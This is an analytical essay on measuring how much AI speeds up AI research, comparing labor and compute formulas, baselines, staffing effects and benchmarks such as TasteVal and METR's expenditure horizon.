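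Some evidence from other companies suggests that extra code does not produce an equal amount of extra software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Anthropic has also reported a bottleneck in review, although *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools.

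The staff's estimates have risen a lot since the March poll. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic employees informally reported an uplift of about 12x. She also made an estimate that doesn't rely on their impressions. She worked backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, and got perhaps 10x. If that is right, Cadillac tasks can't explain most of the 12x. But she calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends on how labor and computing power combine to produce progress.

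### Pricing the output in human hours

Another approach is to take what people produced with AI and estimate how long it would have taken them without AI. This always measures new tasks.

In February 2026, METR's Amy Deng estimated speedup multipliers from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff. She used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the work that succeeded. She measured the staff's actual time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated time to actual time ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

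Deng treats these figures as soft upper limits on the true uplift. In a sample of eight pull requests by one employee, about 47% of the estimated unaided hours were for work the employee would not have done without AI. In an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not have done without it. The model that judged the transcripts also tended to estimate longer times than people did, and its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs.

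The transcripts also leave out the time people spend without Claude Code. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall speedup of 2.5x on the day's tasks. On the other hand, the person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once. METR's trials may have missed gains from working in parallel, because developers in them did one task at a time.

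Deng excluded the time an engineer would need for tasks such as setting up agents, since nobody would do them without AI. Such work is growing. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and staff were building tools to keep track of them. If an estimate counted the hours a person would need to build those tools as time saved, it would treat some of the extra work created by using AI as a benefit.

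Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to public data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days worked by the 41 core contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% comes from only 101 days of work, so it represents about two days, and the share was 1% or less for the rest of 2025. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

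If a day's output would take more than 24 hours to produce without AI, that is good evidence that someone used AI heavily or merged work from several days at once. It doesn't establish that the day was worth three ordinary workdays. Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

Weighting the results by people's old tasks may not solve the problem. METR's note criticises an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The pair found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times as fast. They multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5, a standard approximation that assumes people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of task.

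Cunningham and Whitfill think the estimate is probably too high, even though the 11% describes work as it was before AI, which might suggest a lower bound. They think so because the fivefold speedup comes from requests that people sent to Claude, which are new tasks. A translator may use Claude to translate a simple paragraph five times as fast and still need as long as ever for a difficult contract.

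## Whether computing power is held fixed

When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor than their productivity does, because they also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose an experiment takes a day to design and code and another day to run. A researcher who works four times as fast finishes in a day and a quarter instead of two days, a speedup of 1.6x. A 4x speedup would require the experiment to run four times as fast as well.

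A fast researcher can also use the waiting time, for instance to plan the next experiment more carefully or to test the idea on a smaller model first. A laboratory whose staff work four times as fast should therefore speed up by more than 1.6x, but by less than 4x if it has no more chips than before.

### Greenblatt's conversion

In the Redwood Research article on Mythos Preview, Greenblatt estimates the effect with a Cobb-Douglas formula:

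algorithmic speedup = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, the second term is 1. If the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey is read as serial labor acceleration, algorithmic progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. If algorithms account for Greenblatt's two-thirds share of overall progress and training runs keep growing at their usual rate, overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

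For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). That takes a labor acceleration of about 5.3x. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent on labor and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too.

| Exponent on labor | Algorithmic speedup from 4x labor | Overall speedup from 4x labor | Labor needed to double algorithmic progress | Labor needed to double overall progress |
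|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Kwa uses the same exponent of 0.55 but says Anthropic would reach its threshold of a doubled pace at an uplift of 3.5x. That uplift doubles algorithmic progress, but Anthropic's threshold is for overall progress. If Greenblatt's shares are right, a 3.5x uplift would make overall progress only 1.67x as fast, so 5.3x is the better figure for the threshold.

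Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Different estimates of the share of progress that comes from algorithms could explain most of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland put that share at about half in their 2025 takeoff forecast, and replacing the two thirds in Greenblatt's formula with one half gives 7.4x.

Anthropic's requirement of roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40x, is harder to explain this way. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, the exponent on labor would have to be about 0.25, which is below Greenblatt's whole range. This is another reason to doubt that Anthropic's 4x meant serial labor acceleration.

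Small speedups also shrink when converted to overall progress. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6x as fast but overall progress only 1.15x to 1.2x as fast. The gap is this wide partly because engineering is only part of the labor.

### Where the exponent comes from

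Nobody has measured the exponent directly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, infer it from how AI companies divide their spending. A company that budgets well keeps hiring people and buying chips until another dollar spent on either would bring the same progress. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, each input's exponent then equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending and use 0.67 as its exponent, which leaves about a third for labor.

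With an exponent of one third, 4x labor would make overall progress only 1.4x as fast, and making it twice as fast would take almost 16x labor. But Ho and Whitfill's exponent is for the number of researchers, whereas Greenblatt's is for their speed, which he values more than their number, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. The method also assumes that companies can buy as many chips as they want. If chips are scarce, the exponent on compute is higher than compute's share of spending.

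Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on informal polls of researchers. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute. That implies an exponent of about 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on labor, close to Greenblatt's. Without the adjustment, the exponent on labor would be nearly 0.8.

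They used the adjusted figure to estimate what would happen if everyone at a company worked 30 times as fast. Each person would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, which they thought would reduce the speedup from 30x to about 7x. (They put the remaining speed at 22%, but their formula gives 26%, which would make the speedup nearly 8x.)

The same six researchers thought that ten times their present compute would make them only 1.18x as fast. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, if losing 90% of compute reduces speed to 0.6x, having ten times as much should raise it to 1.67x. Losing compute therefore seems to slow researchers more than gaining it speeds them up, as one would expect if compute and labor are complements. Six people are too few to settle the matter. As a better test, Ho and Whitfill propose assigning researchers compute budgets at random and measuring how much they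 achieve.

### Whether compute sets a ceiling

In a Cobb-Douglas formula, enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. The more general formula also allows for a hard limit:

speed = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below 1, and adding labor while compute is fixed cannot raise the speed above a certain limit. The table shows the speedup from different increases in labor, with compute unchanged.

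| Elasticity | 4x labor | 30x labor | 900x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0x | 5.5x | 30x | No ceiling |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 1.9x | 4.1x | 10x | 32x |
| 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.8x | 5.7x |
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2.0x | 2x |

The bottom row matches the researcher who must wait a day for each experiment. At 4x labor, the choice of formula changes the speedup only from 1.6x to 2.0x, so it matters less for present multipliers than the exponent does. At 900x labor, the choice changes the speedup from 2x to 30x. Greenblatt favors something closer to Cobb-Douglas, but he trusts his formula only for increases below about 30x.

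Researchers at Epoch AI have argued for a ceiling on the speedup by analogy with the rest of the economy. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as today.

Tom Davidson disputes the analogy in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists often estimate these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labor by thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods are closer to Cobb-Douglas, perhaps because companies reorganize to use more of whatever is abundant.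 Davidson thinks fast AI systems might reorganize a laboratory within weeks.

Davidson also argues that chips matter to researchers because they are used to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that these don't take any less computing power because the largest models keep growing. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips.

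This is a good argument against a strict ceiling, but growth in compute may have helped sustain algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a few innovations that work better at larger scales. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that software and compute grew together in the past, so some of the gains credited to software may have depended on the extra compute, and a laboratory that stopped adding chips would not get more gains of that kind.

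Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply ceilings he finds implausibly low. He is judging a situation nobody has observed, and researchers who have imagined it disagree. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each person at their company. The copies would supply 900 times the labor, while compute for experiments and training grew at its usual rate. The interviewees thought AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

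One of them said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so choosing them better could help a lot. Small experiments would benefit most, since coding time is often what limits them, but some techniques fail in small models and work in large ones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put the geometric mean of the five answers at about 5x. Greenblatt's formula gives 4.7x overall for a staff that works 30 times as fast, even without the 30 copies. The typical interviewee therefore either thought the copies would add very little or saw compute as a tighter constraint than Greenblatt does. The five answers ranged from 2x to 20x, so the interviews can't establish whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

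### Estimates from company data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace labor with compute, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no ceiling.

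But experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive, because those models grew so quickly. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support either extreme, depending on whether the second input is raw compute or experiments near the size of the largest models.

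Both estimates rely on 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The estimate of 2.58 fell below 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently.

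Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which treats experiments, training and running AI models as separate uses of compute, any of which could hold back progress. The paper lists the share of research spending that goes to each input among the biggest unknowns. It also estimates that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least roughly 15%. Its estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%.

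### Counting new chips

The multiplier also depends on whether the laboratory may add chips during the comparison. In the definition behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland let the laboratories with and without AI each increase their computing power by perhaps only 1%, and the size of their largest training run by 1% in total. The laboratories may use the increase only to experiment with improved algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this limit may be too strict and is difficult to apply cleanly.

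They also set the amount of compute at the start, using their projection of what the leading company would have if AI did not automate research. They chose this rule because AI systems can make better use of a very large supply of chips than people can. Without the rule, a company could raise its multiplier by buying chips, even if its AI stayed the same. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.71, for example, 4x labor gives a speedup of 1.8x with the original compute and 2.5x with ten times as much. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, 4x labor gives 2x in both cases, so the rule would make no difference.

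A multiplier that compares the current pace of research with a past pace includes the effect of added compute. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). A multiplier meant to isolate AI's contribution excludes that growth. In his example, compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.52 times as productive. AI doubles the research input and the added compute multiplies it by another 2.55, for a total of 5.1x. A company could truthfully report either 2x or 5.1x, depending on whether it holds compute fixed.

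The 5.1x overstates how much faster algorithms would improve, because ideas become harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest this effect is large. They estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after ChatGPT's release and its staff about 2.3-fold. With their exponents, research input more than tripled every year, yet they assume algorithms improved at a constant rate. If that is right, the company needed all the extra input just to maintain its pace.

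A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would then slow down over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of AI's time horizon by about 45% to 50%. The reduction is slightly smaller if researchers' labor also contributes to algorithmic progress and keeps growing.

Forecasters can easily mix a baseline that holds computing power fixed with one that lets it grow. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds experiment compute constant but defines the initial speedup relative to the recent pace of software progress, which companies achieved while adding chips. The mismatch hardly matters at the start, because the pace of progress depends on the chips a laboratory has at the time. Over several years, the mismatch would understate AI's contribution, because people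 working with the same fixed chips would have fallen behind the recent pace.

### The chips that run the AI

AI researchers also run on chips, which a laboratory without AI could use for experiments. A fair no-AI baseline would give those chips back. If a laboratory uses a share s of its research compute to run AI, the correction in Greenblatt's formula is

corrected multiplier = uncorrected multiplier × (1 − s)^0.45

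The uncorrected multiplier assumes that both laboratories have the same compute for experiments. If that multiplier is 2x, correcting for the compute AI uses lowers it to 1.95x when AI uses 5% of the research compute, 1.81x when it uses 20%, and 1.46x when it uses half.

The correction is small for the laboratory in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to spend about 5% of its compute on running AI researchers, which they thought would be enough for 200,000 copies in 2027. Other comparisons do not account for this compute. The Forethought interviewers told participants that the company had enough additional compute, beyond its normal supply, to run the copies. In Greenblatt's trade, a company gives up its AI in return for faster employees, but he does not say whether it could use the freed chips for experiments.

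*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the opposite simplification, counting only the compute used to run AI researchers and leaving out experiments. This is enough to study when AI can replace human thinking, but not how a laboratory should divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments.

### How much compute a researcher needs

One can also fix a result and compare how much compute different researchers need to reach it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this to measure how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results compared with human experts. Its eight tasks include work such as selecting training data and training small language models. The person or model being tested describes each experiment, and a separate AI agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt can use up to 40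 hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. The experts had the same coding agent as the models but could use AI only for coding, not to plan experiments or interpret results.

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs for a score ÷ chip time the model needs for the same score

The best model on TasteVal, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3x, with a confidence interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. If making experiments 2.3 times as efficient is worth as much as having 2.3 times the compute, this corresponds to about 1.45x algorithmic progress, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45. But TasteVal measures serial compute, where each experiment can build on the last. A 2x multiplier means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, which may be worth more than having two chips.

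The result supports Davidson's view that better thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips. However, the tasks are easier than real AI research in an important way, because scoring is quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, though the experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores. The models also relied on known methods. None of the 540 final submissions checked contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

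The trend depends heavily on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. A model can reach the expert's score much sooner and still finish only a little ahead, because late improvements are harder to find.

TasteVal counts chip time for experiments but not the computing power the model uses to think. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38x as efficient, though the confidence interval includes no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as experts in chip time. Even with thinking included, its attempts cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

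### How much progress money buys

METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts labor, AI use and experiments in dollars. It is the budget at which an agent makes as much progress on a problem as people would with the same money. Below that budget the agent makes more progress, and above it people do, because agents tend to find the easy improvements and then stall.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to cut the training time by another 1%. It then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did best, and the highest horizon was about $3,000. With that budget,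 people would have cut the training time by a little over 1%.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, since the agents always had a large group of chips available, but doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons dramatically. The human cost estimate covers only labor, and including the contributors' experiments would make people more expensive and lengthen the agents' horizons. The measure also leaves out people working with agents, and it stops working once agents achieve more than people for the same money at every budget, because the two cost curves no longer cross.

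METR prefers to measure in money rather than time because a laboratory has to pay for both people and agents. But saving money doesn't necessarily speed up research. If an agent does a month's work for a tenth of the price but still takes a month, the result arrives no sooner unless the laboratory spends the savings on more research.

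## Which human workforce the comparison assumes

A laboratory can also use AI to employ fewer people. Its speedup multiplier may then rise even as its research slows down, because the comparison case also excludes the people it dismissed.

Suppose the pace of research depends on labor as it does in Greenblatt's formula, with computing power unchanged:

rate = labor^0.55

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and its AI does as much work as another 100. Research goes 1.46 times as fast as it would with the same people and no AI (2^0.55). If the laboratory then dismisses 50 researchers, it has the labor of 150 people instead of 200, so research slows by about 15%. But the speedup multiplier rises to 1.83 (3^0.55) if the baseline is the remaining 50 people without AI. It falls to 1.25 (1.5^0.55) if the baseline is still the original 100 people without AI.

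| Researchers left | Change in pace | Multiplier over remaining staff | Multiplier over the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 1.46x | 1.46x |
| 50 | −15% | 1.83x | 1.25x |
| 10 | −28% | 3.74x | 1.05x |
| 1 | −31% | 12.7x | 1.01x |

Serial labor acceleration has the same problem. The original staff would have to work twice as fast to make up for losing the AI, and the remaining 50 would have to work three times as fast.

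Hiring has the opposite effect. If the laboratory doubles its staff to 200, research speeds up by 25%, but the multiplier measured against its own staff falls from 1.46x to 1.25x. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year after ChatGPT's release, so hiring has probably distorted these multipliers more than dismissals have.

The example assumes that AI does a fixed amount of work, however many people the laboratory employs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead assumes that if AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so L researchers get as much done as L ÷ (1 − f) would without AI. With half the tasks automated and the same exponent of 0.55, the multiplier is again 1.46x. In this model, dismissing half the staff slows research by 32% but leaves the multiplier unchanged,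 because L cancels out.

METR's assumption seems more accurate while researchers still have to direct and check most of AI's work. As AI needs less supervision, its work depends less on the number of people, and the first example becomes more realistic. Dismissals then affect the multiplier most, and laboratories also have the most reason to make them.

### A workforce projected from past hiring

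Kokotajlo and Lifland describe this problem in a footnote to their takeoff forecast. They write that if a company laid off many employees whom AI had made obsolete, its multiplier "would shoot up" even though its AI was the same. Multipliers would also be hard to compare between companies. With AI that does the work of 100 researchers, a lab of 50 people has a multiplier of 1.83x, while a lab of 1,000 has a multiplier of 1.05x.

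They solve this by replacing every company's actual staff with the same projected workforce, on both sides of the comparison. This workforce has as many researchers as OpenBrain, the leading company in their scenario, would have if its past growth had continued and nobody had automated research. One side also has the assessed company's latest AI. Any new researchers in the projection get time to adapt to the company and its AI.

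If the projected workforce in the example is 100 people, the multiplier stays at 1.46x no matter how many the laboratory dismisses, because it is based on all 100 working with the AI. If the laboratory dismisses 50 of them, the remaining 50 with AI are only 1.25 times as fast as the full 100 would be without it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that their rule makes the multiplier less relevant to any particular company. They were unsure whether it was the right choice and called it the "least bad solution" they had found. The rule works well for a forecast that needs one multiplier for each level of AI ability, but 1.25x is the better figure for judging how fast an actual laboratory is moving.

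They apply the same rule to their milestones. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do the coding of a company's best engineer much faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 agents for each human researcher. They count the researchers the company would have had without automation. Otherwise a company could halve the number of agents it needed by dismissing half its researchers.

The projection depends on which hiring trend the forecaster extends. A staff of 1,000 reaches about 5,300 after two years if it grows 2.3-fold a year, but 2,250 if it grows 1.5-fold a year. Under the formula above, the larger staff would work 1.6 times as fast as the smaller one without any AI. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for the leading company's staff and computing power. Together, these changes delayed its forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year.

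### Ten times the people or ten times the speed

Parallel labor acceleration measures AI's contribution by how much larger the workforce would have to be to match it without AI. In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt specifies that the extra people have the same range of skills as the current staff and already know the company. Real recruits would need training, so it would take more of them to match the AI.

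*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why having ten times as many staff is worth less than having staff who work ten times as fast. A factory can double its output by doubling its workers, machines and materials, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy adds almost nothing. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more people need more coordination. Someone who works ten times as fast can plan ten experiments in succession, each using the results of the last, without extra coordination.

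A simple formula for the loss is

equivalent speed = (increase in staff)^p

If p is 1, extra people are as useful as extra speed. The table shows what ten times the staff would be worth at lower values of p. It uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to convert labor into algorithmic progress.

| p | Equivalent increase in everyone's speed | Algorithmic speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | 5.0x | 2.4x |
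| 0.4 | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 1.5x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if a company's staff already worked 30 times as fast, having 30 times as many people would triple its pace, with a range of 1.5x to 6x. They expected 7x from the extra speed alone, so the two estimates together imply a p of about 0.6. They expect the extra researchers to help by designing each experiment more carefully, watching it and stopping it early, and by doing more theoretical work, which needs few chips.

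The dismissal example generously assumed that 100 extra researchers would double the speed. If p is 0.7, the multipliers are smaller, but the dismissals still misleadingly raise the multiplier over the laboratory's own staff, from 1.31x to 1.53x. The multiplier over the original 100 is then 1.17x.

Trammell doubts that any fixed value of p can hold for a very large workforce. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they need time to find, install and test improvements. He argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. If he is right, parallel labor acceleration may eventually be undefined, because AI could speed up a company more than any number of extra people could.

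AI agents might be able to work together in larger numbers than people can, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. He proposes testing at what group size additional agents stop helping, by giving larger and larger groups a fixed time to work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun.

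METR's survey question about copies of oneself applies Greenblatt's trade to a single job. Suppose someone would need two months without AI to match a month's work with it. Replacing them should then take about 2.7 copies without AI if p is 0.7, or about 5.7 if p is 0.4. The survey answers showed no clear gap between the time multiplier and the number of copies, perhaps because p is close to 1 for such a small change. Replacing one member of a 20-person team with three people makes the team only 10% larger. The answers therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a whole company became ten times as large.

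### Three imaginary corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) proposes a way to think about such large changes. It describes three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of Nvidia H100 chip use, but very different workforces.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
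| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | 10 million years | 10 million years | 10 million years |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers who are as good as the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast. AutomatedCorp has 50 years because the AI researchers would experience one calendar year as 50.

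The thought experiment begins with SlowCorp, which is easier to judge. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. By that guess, NormalCorp's workforce makes it at least ten times as productive as SlowCorp with the same chip time. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, so he expects it to be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects much less from AutomatedCorp has to explain why adding labor would affect productivity so much less than removing it.

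The headcounts allow for some difference of this kind. SlowCorp has a fifth as many employees as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. If p is 0.7 for the fivefold difference and 0.3 for the 50-fold difference, each changes speed roughly threefold.

On these guesses, AutomatedCorp's multiplier is 20x relative to NormalCorp and at least 200x relative to SlowCorp. The 20x figure therefore assumes a baseline company with 4,000 employees, many of them very good.

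Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why the two steps might differ. A week may be too short even to start a project. NormalCorp may also have chosen a sensible balance of people and chips, and moving away from that balance could do more harm in one direction than good in the other. Similarly, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help.

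They doubt that this matters much, because the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without making either people or chips useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. A human company would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could use the same argument about balance to conclude that human speed would bring little benefit. This is a good reply to someone who only assumes that returns to labor diminish sharply at the present level, but it can't prove that assumption wrong, and the 10x and 20x are still guesses.

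### Taking AI away overnight

A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that SlowCorp would be hopeless mainly because today's AI research methods are badly suited to having 625,000 chips per researcher, rather than because its staff are slow. The reader argued that if the whole field had developed with so few researchers, companies would have learned to spread a training run over many more chips and finish it in a day, and would have automated more of the routine tuning. A SlowCorp from that world would do much better, though the reader could not say by how much.

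The same problem affects any comparison with researchers who have no AI. If a laboratory lost its AI tonight, it would be left with code that few employees had read, tools for managing agents it no longer had, and perhaps too few engineers. A laboratory that had never had AI would have hired more people, written code for people to maintain, and built different tools.

In the example with 100 researchers and AI worth another 100, suppose that losing AI overnight would leave the staff only 80% as productive as they would be with time to adapt. Suppose also that a laboratory that had never had AI would have hired 40 more people.

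| Comparison case | Labor without AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The same staff the day after losing AI | 80 | 1.66x |
| The same staff after adapting | 100 | 1.46x |
| A laboratory that never had AI | 140 | 1.22x |

All three figures could appear in a report as the speedup over no AI. The 1.66x figure is useful for planning for an outage, but it overstates how much of the laboratory's research is due to AI. The 1.22x figure is a better estimate of that.

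METR's trials came close to removing AI overnight, since developers had to work without it on some tasks while using it on others. The sudden removal probably made little difference in early 2025, when they were working on projects that people had written and knew well. It would matter more at a company where AI writes most of the code. Greenblatt's trade does not specify how long employees have to adapt.

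The workforce Kokotajlo and Lifland project is closer to that of a world that never had AI, at least in the number of researchers. They also recognise that a laboratory with different AI might pursue different research, and they ask forecasters to reduce such differences to a single measure of progress.

Even the number of researchers is uncertain in a world where AI coding tools never worked. AI companies sell the same tools that their engineers use, so without them the companies would have needed more engineers but had less revenue to pay them. Extending a past hiring trend gives a definite number but doesn't settle which effect would have been larger.

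### Median researchers and the best ones

A baseline of 100 researchers also depends on how good they are. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare a version of their company where everyone was as good as its best employee with one where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast with the best people. Better choice and interpretation of experiments alone would make it 3.25 times as fast.

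Real companies employ researchers of mixed ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that replacing a company's present staff with the best researchers would speed it up 2.5x, which is half, on a logarithmic scale, of the 6.25x gain from replacing median researchers with the best. If AI makes the company five times as fast as its present staff would be without AI, its multiplier is 12.5x over a staff of median researchers and 2x over a staff of the best.

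Eight friends' guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence, but later estimates also put the gap at several-fold. Lifland had estimated that top researchers are 3.7x better than median researchers at choosing experiments, and the AI Futures Project reports in its 2026 update that he raised this estimate to 4x. *TasteVal* used the best expert attempt on each task as its baseline, so the 2.3x multiplier for Opus 5.5 would presumably have been higher against a typical attempt.

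Differences in researcher quality also change the dismissal example. If the laboratory keeps its 50 most productive researchers, who were doing 80% of the human work, research slows by 6% and the multiplier over the remaining staff is 1.56x. Someone who counted only the number of researchers would expect a 15% slowdown and report 1.83x.

Output per person can change for the same reason. Kwa points out that Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per contributor counts anyone who wrote code in the past 12 months. If salespeople start to code, they lower the average unless they write more than the typical engineer. Suppose 100 engineers each produce eight times as much code as before, and 50 salespeople begin producing twice the old engineering average. Output per contributor is now six times the old level instead of eight, even though the salespeople have added to the company's total.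 The 8x could instead be too high if people who rarely coded have stopped, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

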